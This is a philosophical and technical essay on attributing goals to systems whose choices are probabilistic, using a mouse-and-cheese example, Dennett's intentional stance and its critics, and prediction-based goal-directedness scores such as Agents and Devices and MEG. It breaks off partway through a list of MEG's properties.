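# Attributing goals to systems whose choices are probabilistic

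## What it means for a choice to be a probabilistic function of a state

Attributing a goal to a system means explaining or predicting what it does by an outcome it tends to bring about. People do this with each other, biologists do it with animals and cells, and engineers do it with machines. The practice is easiest to defend when the system behaves the same way every time. For example, a dog that always heads for its bowl presumably wants what is in the bowl. Many systems vary more in what they do. A foraging bacterium sometimes swims straight on and sometimes turns at random. A person offered the same two snacks may take the crisps on Monday and the chocolate on Tuesday. A language model (a program that writes text a word or so at a time) draws each next word from a set of probabilities. The state of such a system determines only how likely each action is. Can such a system have goals,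 and can its choices count as its own?

A mouse is in the middle of a corridor with a piece of cheese at one end. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can smell which. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and the wrong way the other 20%. Most people would say that the mouse wants the cheese, and then hesitate over the 20%. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar mouse to illustrate a numerical score for how goal-directed a piece of behaviour is.

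### States, policies and utilities

The mouse's internal state is the condition inside it that its next action depends on. This includes what it has just smelled and any hunger, memory or fatigue that affects the action. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If only the smell matters, the whole policy is that the mouse goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 after a smell from the left, with the probabilities reversed after a smell from the right.

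A policy can also depend on the system's whole history of what it has encountered and done. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, a book on how limited agents ought to choose, defines a policy this way, calls it a "strategy", and stresses that it only describes what the agent is disposed to do. The mouse need not have the rule stored anywhere in its brain. A tossed coin also has a policy in this sense, so having a policy is far from enough for having a goal.

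If a choice depends on history, the internal state must record that history. Nicoletti and Celani (2026), in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, describe an agent by a set of internal states, a policy for acting in each, and a second rule, possibly also random, for moving to a new state after each action and observation. One of their test cases is a simulated bacterium-like forager that either detects a chemical or doesn't at each step. If it detects the chemical now but did not at the previous step, it keeps going. If it has just lost the chemical, it turns in a random direction. If the last two readings agree, it picks between the two actions with equal probability. Four internal states, one for each combination of two readings, reproduce this behaviour exactly. The action is certain in the two states where the readings differ and random in the two where they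 agree.

Another of their simulated agents adds up the digits it receives and acts on whether the total is odd or even. Their method, which uses only the agent's behaviour, recovered a model with three states and no running total. So the states an observer infers may be a summary of what matters for action, and the agent's internal mechanism may be quite different.

A utility function represents a goal as a numerical ranking of outcomes. In the mouse's case, getting the cheese can have a utility of +1 and missing it −1. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With a perfect nose, going towards the smell has an expected utility of 1. If the nose were wrong one time in ten, it would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The mouse's actual policy is to go towards the smell 80% of the time, so even with a perfect nose its expected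 utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 per trial, compared with 1 if it always went towards the smell. Icard points out that the utilities may be the theorist's rather than the animal's. They can stand for offspring, pleasure, or a task set by an experimenter, so assigning them does not by itself imply a view about what the mouse wants.

Textbook decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, every time. To get from utilities to an 80% mouse takes a rule that lets worse actions through. The most widely used one is the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule:

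P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b))

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, and the sum in the denominator runs over every available action b. The rationality parameter, β, controls how strongly the choice favors actions with higher expected utility. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. If β is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, then going towards the cheese has weight exp(ln 2) = 2, going away has weight exp(−ln 2) = 1/2, and the probability of going towards it is 2 / (2 + 1/2) = 0.8.

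With two actions, the choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the gap in expected utility. Utilities of +10 and −10 with a β one tenth as large would therefore give the mouse the same choice probabilities. We cannot tell from the 80% whether the mouse cares a little and chooses carefully or cares a lot and chooses carelessly. It is not obvious that this is a real difference, since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary.

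The epsilon-greedy rule is a cruder alternative. The mouse takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and one of the others at random with probability ε, so ε = 0.2 gives the 80%. In a common variant, the random pick can also be the best action, so ε has to be 0.4. MacDermott and colleagues use softmax, and they note that an earlier method for telling agents from devices, by Orseau and colleagues, assumed epsilon-greedy behaviour.

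The two rules give the same probabilities for this mouse, but they differ when the utilities or options change. If the utilities double to +2 and −2 while β stays fixed, the softmax mouse goes the right way about 94% of the time, while the epsilon-greedy mouse stays at 80%. The rules also differ if the utilities stay at their original values and the corridor gains a third arm containing a crumb worth 0. At β = ln 2, the softmax mouse then goes for the cheese 57% of the time, the crumb 29% and the empty arm 14%. It chooses the crumb more often than the empty arm because the crumb has higher utility, whereas the epsilon-greedy mouse chooses each of them 10% of the time. Fitting either rule to an animal's choices does not explain why it sometimes goes the wrong way.

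### Four readings of the same 80%

People, like the mouse, don't always make the same choice when given the same options. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky showed subjects ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, and a large fraction of the subjects gave different answers to the same question (recounted in Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015, *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*). Economists usually assume that people have a stable ranking of options, which should produce the same answer each time. Their attempts to explain the discrepancy suggest three ways to interpret the mouse's 80%, and a fourth comes from asking what the observer has failed to see.

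Perhaps the mouse always wants the cheese, and a wrong turn is a mistake relative to that goal. It might misread the smell, get distracted, or move the wrong way by accident. In the drift diffusion model, a standard model of this kind, noisy evidence for each option accumulates until the total crosses a threshold and triggers a choice. The total drifts on average towards the better option, but noise can push it over the threshold for the worse one, and does so more often when the options are close in value.

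Establishing that an error is merely an error takes some work. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) had 17 rats judge whether a one-second train of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. The rats made some errors, called lapses, however easy the question was. They lapsed on average 21% of the time with clicks alone, 17% with flashes alone and 6% with both, whereas slips of the paw, or a fixed ε, should affect all three kinds of trial equally. The rats also lapsed more on trials where the flashes were just as noticeable but carried almost no information, which counts against inattention as the explanation. A softmax rule whose randomness grew with the rats' uncertainty fitted better, and changing the reward for one response changed only the lapses associated with that response. Pisupati and colleagues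 conclude that the rats were exploring, trying the doubtful option in case it was rewarded. If so, many of the apparent blunders served a purpose, though this doesn't require that a rat decides to be random.

Alternatively, the mouse carries out its wishes perfectly and the wishes change. On four occasions out of five it would rather have the cheese, and on the fifth it would rather do something else, such as keep away from that end of the corridor. This is a random utility model: each time, the agent draws a utility function from a fixed distribution and does the best thing according to that one. No step in the wrong direction is then a mistake. Icard proves that if the random utilities follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the resulting choices obey the softmax rule exactly. A good softmax fit is therefore no evidence for faulty execution over changing goals. (The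 same mathematics also covers a population in which 80 mice out of 100 always go for the cheese and 20 never do, but there no single mouse chooses stochastically.)

The agent may also be choosing to randomise. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) models a person who chooses the best of all possible mixtures of the available options. Someone who wants to hedge, for example, may prefer a 50% chance of each of two gambles to either gamble for certain. An agent who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a mixture, so this reading requires a different kind of preference or another reason to randomise, such as an opponent who is good at guessing. On this reading, the agent has a stable goal, makes no errors in acting on it, and deliberately chooses the 80% probability.

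An experimenter can test for deliberate randomising by removing an option. Suppose a person splits her choices equally between gambles A and B, as a hedge, and never takes C. Without B she can no longer hedge this way, so she may switch to C altogether, and her rate of choosing A falls from a half to zero. Randomly changing tastes cannot produce this drop, because any taste that ranks A above both B and C still ranks A above C when B is gone. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, deliberate randomising must produce such a drop for some set of options, while random utility models never do. Testing the mouse this way would again require a corridor with a third arm.

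Agranov and Ortoleva asked subjects to choose between the same lotteries several times. When the repeats of a question were far apart, 90% of subjects changed their answers. More surprisingly, 71% did so when the same question came three times in a row and they knew it would. This switching is hard to attribute to mood, which should not change back and forth between consecutive questions, or to error, since someone who has gathered no new information has no new chance to misjudge. About 29% of subjects also paid a small fee, at least once, to let a simulated coin decide. Agranov and Ortoleva concede that tastes that change from one question to the next would also explain the switching.

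Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, accept that some people like to randomise, but deny that this explains ordinary inconsistency. In their reanalysis of older data and in three new experiments, people were inconsistent mainly when they were close to indifferent, as noisy valuation predicts. When people explicitly chose how to mix the options, their mixtures did not match the proportions in their repeated choices. When using a coin to decide cost money, subjects did so 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never did. The paper seems to be right about ordinary inconsistency. But its reanalysis covers questions repeated far apart, and it is harder to explain as noise why people switched answers when a question was repeated back to back.

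It may also be that nothing random happens in the mouse. Its full state would then determine what it does, and the observer, who can see the smell but not the rest of that state, would get a probability by averaging over what is hidden. Some of the apparent randomness in laboratory animals does arise this way. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* found that mice sorting sounds or images moved between several distinct states of performance, which the animals' arousal and stray movements helped predict. The models in *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* attribute some apparent lapses to the influence of earlier trials. Neither finding shows that the animals are deterministic, but both explain part of the apparent randomness by factors an observer could have missed.

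Watching the mouse for longer will not settle the matter. Icard proves that, given finitely many possible observations and actions, any random policy yields the same distribution of behaviour as a single random draw, made beforehand, from a set of deterministic rules. For one trial with the mouse there are four such rules. Suppose the mouse follows "go towards the smell" with probability 0.64, "go left regardless" with 0.16, "go right regardless" with 0.16 and "go away from the smell" with 0.04. When the cheese is on the left, the first two rules take the mouse there, so it goes left with probability 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. Someone who observed only smells and steps could not tell this mouse from one that sniffs and then tosses a weighted coin. The two mice still differ, because only the first has a rule fixed before it sniffs, and anyone who knew that rule and where the cheese was could predict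 its choice with certainty. Whether the coarser probabilities of a deterministic system leave room for volition is a further dispute.

The hidden-state reading is compatible with any of the others, since what the observer fails to see might be a tired leg, a passing wish or a private method of randomising. It is about where the chance comes from, whereas the other readings are about how the variation relates to the mouse's goal.

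### Three questions about the mouse

"Does the mouse want the cheese?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether the mouse has a goal, and to what degree, is a different question from which goal it has. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two questions when they contrast their own measure with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a system's goal from its behaviour and so assume that it has one. Someone might also be quite sure that the mouse has a goal but unable to say whether it is the cheese or just the smell of cheese, since the two always go together in this corridor.

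The remaining question is whether the choice is the mouse's own. Suppose an experimenter had fitted the mouse with an implant that sent it the wrong way on one trial in five. The mouse might still have the goal of getting cheese, but the wrong turns would not be its choices. The case is less clear when an agent deliberately uses a coin to decide. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) imagines a driver at a stop sign at an empty crossing, where there is a small chance that a police officer is watching. The driver considers tossing a coin to decide whether to stop. Icard remarks that doing this gives up some authority over the action, but the driver would still have made the decision to toss the coin.

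Philosophers and theorists have given four main accounts of what it is to have a goal. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a mouse wants cheese to the extent that treating it as wanting cheese helps predict what it does. On an account from economics, the mouse's goal is whatever utility function fits the frequencies of its choices. Other theorists require a state inside the mouse that is directed at getting the cheese and helps cause its movements. Still others treat pursuing a goal as a kind of optimisation, and they must then explain how the mouse differs from a river running downhill.

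## The view that goals are whatever makes a system predictable

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three stances that someone playing chess against a computer can take to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player predicts the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but nobody could do the calculation, and people mostly take this stance towards a computer when it has broken down. From the design stance, the player ignores the circuits and assumes that the program will run as its designers intended. People predict alarm clocks this way, but by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for their own designers to follow. That leaves the intentional stance, from which the player assumes that the machine wants to win and knows where the pieces are, looks for its best move, and expects it to make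 that move.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, breaks the intentional stance into steps. We first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, which by default is every truth that matters to its interests and that it has had a chance to learn, and what it ought to want, starting with basics like food and survival. Finally, we work out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predict that it will do that. One of Dennett's examples from 1971 is a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about mouse brains.

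As a method, this is hardly controversial. Dennett also makes the more daring claim that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way across many situations. In 1971 he noted that his definition did not say that such systems "really" have beliefs, but by 1981 he held that anything this strategy can be used to predict well is a believer in the fullest sense.

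### Thermostats, lecterns and Martians

On this view, far too many things seem to have goals. Dennett points out that we can treat a lectern as a rational agent that stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. He answers that we already knew the lectern would not move and made up the beliefs and desires to fit, so attributing them did not help us predict anything.

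We can predict a thermostat well by saying that it turns on the boiler when it "believes" the room is too cold. Dennett accepts it as the most minimal case of a believer, with perhaps half a dozen beliefs. Even these are barely about heat, because the same device with different attachments could control the water level in a tank. Suppose engineers let it see whether occupants are shivering, give it some knowledge of geography, and have it buy its own fuel. With each addition, its insides could do fewer other jobs, and there is more reason to say that its states are about the temperature of this room. Dennett thinks people differ from thermostats in this same way, to a very large degree, and that there is no particular point at which real belief begins.

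*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. In every case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. A plain thermostat does badly on this test because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

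If goals depend on what helps us predict, they may seem to depend on us. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians who could predict human beings particle by particle, without thinking of us as wanting anything. From their point of view, we might then have no desires. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, countless other movements of the fingers and vocal cords would have had the same effect on the market, and a list of particle positions does not show what those movements have in common. Dennett says that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is a matter of fact.

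### Patterns with noise in them

This view doesn't require a system to do the same thing every time. Dennett remarked in 1971 that we can treat chess computers as intentional systems whether or not their operations are determinate. Predictions from the intentional stance are often only probabilistic. A typical chess position has many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen with any merit, so the stance narrows the options without identifying which move will be played. Dennett also bets that if you ask a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five, though a few will mishear the question or be obstinate.

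In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains how a pattern can be real even though the data depart from it. He shows six pictures, labelled A to F, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed them all, putting down ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars, and adding random noise. The noise levels from A to F are 25%, 10%, 25%, 1%, 33% and 50% (reprinted with the paper in Bedau and Humphreys 2008, *Emergence*). The bars are almost perfect in D and have vanished in F, where each dot is as likely to be wrong as right.

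Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot, which here takes 900 bits, one per dot. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions is much shorter for D, which has only about nine exceptions, but saves nothing for F. The frames in between need more care than Dennett gives them. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so a simple list of exceptions stops saving space at around 10% noise, and A, C and E would fail the test. They pass if the exceptions are encoded more efficiently. By a standard formula from information theory, the noise then takes an average of about 73 bits in D, 420 in B, 730 in A and C, and 820 in E, plus a little to describe the bars. The bars therefore count as a real pattern in every frame except F, though in E they shorten the description by less than a tenth.

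The mouse from the corridor, which goes the wrong way 20% of the time, falls between B and A. Suppose we know where the cheese was on each of 1,000 trials and want to record where the mouse went. Listing its turns takes 1,000 bits. If we say that it goes towards the cheese and then encode the exceptions efficiently, we need about 720. For a mouse that goes the right way half the time, we would still need 1,000. For one that goes the wrong way 80% of the time, we would need about 720 again, but the pattern would be that it avoids the cheese. Dennett also likes to make the point with money. Someone who bets a dollar at even odds that our mouse will go towards the cheese will make 60 cents a trial on average, which would be hard to explain if the pattern were an illusion.

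The test depends on what we want the description to do. The Bactra Review's piece on Dennett's later book *Brainchildren* points out that randomness is easy to compress if we only need to reproduce the statistics, since we can model a coin toss by tossing a coin. By that standard, "goes to the cheese with probability 0.8" is a complete description of our mouse. But "turns left or right at random" describes a mouse with no interest in cheese just as completely, and is shorter. Brevity distinguishes the two mice only if we have to recover, or bet on, their actual turns.

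Compression also doesn't distinguish a goal from a reflex. "Turns towards the smell" saves exactly as many bits as "tries to get the cheese". To tell them apart, we have to change the situation. Dennett (1971) imagines a mouse that has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose. If the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it would miss the bar if we moved it an inch further away. We expect the mouse to take a fifth step. The case for saying that our mouse wants the cheese rests on facts like this at least as much as on the 80%.

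It is also unclear how far the example of the dots carries over. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) accepts that data are compressible exactly when they contain a pattern, but argues that the practice of data scientists complicates Dennett's next step of treating a high-level model as a compressed version of a system's detailed behavior.

Dennett allows that several patterns can be real at once. Another observer might notice that the mouse makes mistakes mainly when it is tired, and so predict it with fewer errors but more work. Both observers would make money betting on their predictions. In another of Dennett's examples, two people interpret a woman called Ella differently. They agree about most of what she will do, but one expects her to kill herself and the other does not. Dennett argues that even if she does, this need not settle who was right about her beliefs and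 desires. Each has been wrong about her before and put it down to noise, and they may do equally well over the long run. This is hard to accept about something as grave as an intention to die, but it follows if a desire is nothing more than its place in a good predictive scheme.

The noise can also arise in a deterministic system. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one fixed rule, with no randomness or hidden information. In principle, one could build a chess computer out of these cells. An observer could predict its next move perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells, or much faster but imperfectly by asking what a good player would do. The faster method would sometimes fail because the program was not a perfect player, or because stray debris on the grid had broken it. So a system can be deterministic at one level of description and noisy at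 another, a point the philosopher Christian List uses to defend free will.

### Agents who are not rational

A mouse's wrong turns are easy to write off as noise, but we usually explain people's mistakes by what they believed and wanted. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argues that Dennett has made this impossible, because his intentional systems believe and want what they ought to. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer the wrong change, we conclude that he is not good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to steal two cents. A man who knows that chocolate gives him a week of painful hives buys a bar at the checkout because he really wants it. If beliefs and desires are rational by definition, we cannot describe either of these people. Stich adds that the psychology of human reasoning errors would be incoherent.

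Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. The first, which he calls the hard line, keeps the ideal of rationality and plays down the exceptions. Dennett says that when people become seriously irrational, there may be no fact about what they believe, and we fall back on the design stance, as we sometimes do with the insane. He adds that evolution should make such cases rare. Stich answers that we don't fall back on the design stance when a boy gets his sums wrong, and that evolution favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and then treats every similar food as poisonous may be wrong about most of them but live longer as a result.

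The soft line starts from rationality and then adds whatever weaknesses we find, such as a bad memory or poor arithmetic. Dennett wrote in 1981 that we begin with perfect rationality and revise downwards, and that harmful desires need a special explanation. Stich thinks the soft line is much better than the hard one, but he would still drop the ideal of rationality. He thinks we measure other people against ourselves, which is why we find familiar mistakes so easy to understand.

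The softmax rule puts a soft line in mathematical form, since it keeps the goal fixed and uses β to account for mistakes. Dennett wrote that building a permitted amount of error into the theory of belief would be like adding a rule to chess that allowed a certain number of illegal moves. That objection would be fair if β were meant to define rationality, but it has much less force if β is a measured fact about a mouse. A better objection is that an observer who can add any weakness can fit any behaviour. Dennett's own test of real patterns helps here, since every extra weakness makes the description longer. Stich's objection seems to me to refute the idea that agents with goals must be ideally rational, but the idea that goals are what make agents predictable can survive it.

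### Where talk of goals comes from

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objects in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) that the intentional stance does not reduce agency to simpler concepts. Taking the stance means predicting a system by asking what a rational agent would do, which assumes we already know what a rational agent is. This matters when we ask whether a machine that has not been built will have goals, because there is no behaviour to predict. A contributor to the Alignment Forum discussion *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter* similarly accepts the stance as an account of the human concept of agency but thinks that arguments about AI risk need something more, such as details of the mechanism.

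Dennett had conceded much of this in 1971. He called intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it presupposes intelligence instead of explaining it. A theorist who describes part of a brain as sending a message takes out a "loan of intelligence", because the description assumes someone inside who can read the message. The theorist still has to find a mechanism that does the job without such a reader, and the intentional stance does not supply one.

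*The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) goes further and calls Dennett's account circular, because he defines the intentional stance in terms of belief and then explains belief in terms of the stance. The paper tries to derive goals and beliefs from ordinary physical reasoning. It imagines an "ultra-scientist" who understands physics but has no notion of a mind. She studies a small blob on the floor below two chutes. A ball rolls down a rugged slope and falls out of one of the chutes within five seconds, and in over 90% of trials the blob ends up directly beneath the ball. She also knows the blob's top speed.

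The scientist knows nothing about the blob's insides, but she can still predict roughly where it will be after three seconds. If it is going to reach the left chute in time, and can only move so fast, it must already be on the left side of the floor by then. She is predicting the near future from the more distant future, so the later outcome serves as a goal even though she never mentions what the blob wants.

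The argument also works when the outcome is only probable. In the worked example, the way the ball is released predicts its chute 99% of the time, and the blob ends up under the ball 90% of the time. Half of all releases are left releases, which usually send the ball left. In every 100 trials, the blob misses the ball 10 times and the ball takes the unpredicted chute once. At worst, all 11 of these exceptions fall among the 50 left releases, so the blob must go left after at least 39 of them, or 78%.

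Beliefs become relevant when something changes the outcome without affecting the blob. The scientist encloses the slope in a lead-lined box and switches on a magnetic field, which diverts a ball from the left chute to the right. If no influence of the field reaches the blob, it should still go left. She can predict this by imagining a world without the field, which plays the role of a false belief, and asking what would bring the blob to the ball in that world.

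This partly answers Ngo's complaint by giving a physical condition for when talk of goals is useful, which is when it is easier to predict where a system will end up than how it will get there. But a rock rolling down a rugged hill also meets this condition, as McGregor and Chrisley themselves point out in criticising Dennett's Martians. The part about false beliefs has odd instances too, since the rock would keep rolling as if the pond at the bottom of the hill were full even if someone had drained it. McGregor and Chrisley claim only to have found conditions for using explanations that appeal to something like goals and beliefs, and they decline to say what follows about the system itself.

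### As-if goals and real ones

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) take what McGregor calls the "as-if" approach. An observer may attribute a goal and matching beliefs to a system if its behaviour would be the best possible way to achieve that goal in some imagined environment. Usually more than one such attribution is possible, and they prove that every system allows at least a trivial one. They stay neutral on whether a "true" agent needs something else. Even if thermostats lack some vital ingredient, they argue, a theory of the sense in which a thermostat behaves like an agent is worth having.

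Related work differs on what justifies attributing a goal to a system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and a goal, and does not compare how well the stances predict. *Agents and Devices* (2018) is closer to Dennett and compares the stances by calculation.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle distinguishes having a mental state from merely behaving as if one had it. A thirsty person's thirst is intrinsic, whereas a lawn that we call thirsty because nobody has watered it has only as-if thirst. Water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to find the easiest way to the bottom, and Searle argues that if this were enough for having a mind, everything would have one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that accounts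 like Dennett's establish at most an as-if notion of agency.

Dennett could treat water running downhill like the lectern, since someone who knows the shape of the hill gains little by adding that the water wants to get down. But he doesn't draw a sharp line between real believers and as-if ones, because he thinks trying to sort them would either go on forever or end in an arbitrary ruling. He quotes an electrician who told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground, and says the intentional stance works there too, at least a little. He thinks it is better to ask how much the stance lets us predict and how richly the system is connected to its surroundings.

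That explains why a person is so unlike a lawn without using Searle's distinction, but it does not show that the distinction is empty. Thirst is something a person feels, and we can predict when people will drink without learning whether they feel anything. But this is a problem mainly for Dennett's claim about what it is to have a mind. Someone who only wants to know whether the mouse's movements are directed at the cheese may be able to ignore its feelings.

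Ned Block's objection is harder to set aside in this way, because it concerns how the behaviour comes about. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, and we could predict it very well by taking the intentional stance. Block thinks it would have the intelligence of a toaster. His objection would still apply if the machine's choices were probabilistic, since it could store several good replies and pick one at random.

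One reply is that no such machine could exist. If there are 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there are 10^81 possible sequences of 27 remarks, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett stresses in *True Believers* that making a system slightly more capable tends to require enormously more complexity in its design. Brains must handle this complexity in some compact way, so the stance's success with something as versatile as a person is good evidence of real organisation inside. Block can answer that his machine only has to be possible in principle, because Dennett's claim is about what it is to have beliefs.

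The appeal to size also doesn't help with small cases. A table with two rows, plus a die that comes up "wrong way" one time in five, would reproduce everything our mouse does in the corridor. It would not reproduce the rest of the mouse's life, in which the mouse finds its way round new obstacles and avoids cats.

Dennett admits that a system's internal workings can matter. He grants that we would have to think again about some apparent people if we discovered that they were puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich points out that it is hard to see why on Dennett's account, since the puppets would be just as predictable as before, and by the same method. The natural explanation is that the goals we had attributed to the puppets were really the Martians'.

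## Scoring goal-directedness by prediction

Dennett held that how well the intentional stance works for a given system is a matter of fact. If so, we should be able to measure it by comparing predictions made with and without attributing a goal to the system. Since 2018, AI researchers have proposed several ways of doing this. They differ mainly in the baseline they use for comparison, which may be a good description of the system as a set of reflexes or only chance.

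### Agents against devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg compare two ways of describing a system, as a device or as an agent. A device follows a rule, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right", that gives the probability of each output directly from its inputs so far. An agent has a goal, and the observer predicts its actions by working out which ones would best serve that goal. The agents follow the epsilon-greedy rule, with an error rate of ε.

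The observer doesn't know in advance which device or which agent to consider. For each family, the observer therefore lists the candidates, gives each a weight, and averages the probabilities they assign to what the system actually did. Call these averages M_device and M_agent. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

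The average likelihoods are tiny for any long run of behaviour, so it is easier to work with their negative natural logarithms, called negative log likelihoods. A lower value means a better prediction, and each point of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring hypothesis by about 2.7.

Suppose we watch the corridor mouse for 100 trials, 50 with the cheese on each side, and it goes toward the cheese 40 times out of 50 for each side. The agent description has one unknown, ε. If every value of ε is equally likely at the start, the predicted chance that the next move is correct is (correct moves so far + 1) / (moves so far + 2). The device description keeps a separate tally for each smell, because a device might react reliably to one smell and not at all to the other. The total log loss in nats, where lower is better, is 52.3 for the agent description, 54.0 for the device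 description and 69.3 for predicting by coin toss. If the two descriptions were equally likely at the start, the odds are now about five to one that the mouse is an agent.

The agent description scores higher here only because it has one error rate to estimate instead of two. A description of a device that turns towards the smell with a single error rate would have scored the same. So the comparison depends on which devices the observer includes. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe their result as a subjective probability.

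The test of the method uses a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices react to the kind of cell straight ahead and to the last move, which makes 24 situations, and the observer learns the probabilities of the four possible moves in each. Each agent's goal is to reach one of the four balloons.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
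|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | practically 0 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | 99.999% |
| Changed balloons on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | practically 100% |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

The clumsy 66-step journey is stronger evidence of agency than the direct one. Reaching a balloon that far away takes many correct moves, so even a journey with a lot of wandering provides plenty of evidence.

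When the triangle changed balloons, it set off for the magenta one, turned away before reaching it, and went to the green one. A model of an agent with a single fixed goal predicts this path badly, with a negative log likelihood of 92.14. The device description would have predicted it much better, so an observer who assumed that goals never change would have mistaken the triangle for a device. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent's goal change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, which reduced the negative log likelihood to 30.30. Letting the goal change freely would be no better than fixing it, since a new goal at every step could explain any path. The falling probability of a switch penalizes each change of goal that an explanation assumes.

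When the triangle moved at random, predicting each of the four moves with probability 1/4 would have given 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, a better score than either description. Bayes' rule had to divide all the probability between the two candidates, so the 92% for "device" doesn't mean that the triangle behaved much like a device. The circling result shows that the triangle was not heading for one of the four balloons, but it might have had a goal that was not on the list. The device description also won when the triangle turned at every wall it met, but nobody had entered "avoid walls" as a possible goal.

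A purely reactive system can still be classified as an agent. For example, one part of the Go program AlphaGo picks moves without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well.

In principle, the observer could include every possible device by considering all computer programs and halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. But some of those programs work out the best way to reach a goal and then do it. A device description can therefore copy any agent with a fixed number of extra bits, which limits the agent description's advantage however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. They worry that everything will then look like an agent, because agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time their planning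 takes, so they also suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily. These adjustments are defensible, but the observer has to make them, and they can change the answer.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues leave out the devices and measure how much better than chance a goal predicts what a system does. They call this score maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

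To compute the score for the mouse, we start with a causal diagram of three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. The cheese's position influences the mouse's movement, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. We then label the movement as the decision and getting the cheese as the target, and propose a utility function of +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

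This doesn't yet predict anything, because we haven't assumed anything about how competent the mouse is. MEG allows for every level of competence. For each expected utility the mouse could achieve, we take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible (randomness is usually measured by entropy). That way we assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its degree of success. For a single choice, these are exactly the softmax policies, one for each value of β, which gives us a reason besides convenience to use softmax here.

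We then pick the β that predicts the mouse best and subtract what we would have got by assuming pure chance:

MEG = max over β of E[ln P_β(action | state)] − ln(1/n)

Here E is the average over what the mouse really does, and n is the number of actions available. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

For our mouse the best β is ln 2, which predicts a correct move with probability 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats per trial. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. The 0.19 nats per trial is equivalent to the roughly 280 bits per 1,000 trials that we saved earlier by describing the mouse as going towards the cheese.

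Overestimating the mouse's accuracy lowers the score. At β = 1, we would expect the mouse to be right 88% of the time, and the score would be only 0.17. If we expected perfection, a single wrong turn would ruin the prediction. The score rises slowly at first as the mouse becomes more accurate. It is 0.02 for a mouse that is right 60% of the time and 0.49 for one that is right 95% of the time.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of MEG:

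- Rescaling the utilities, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference, because β adjusts to compensate.
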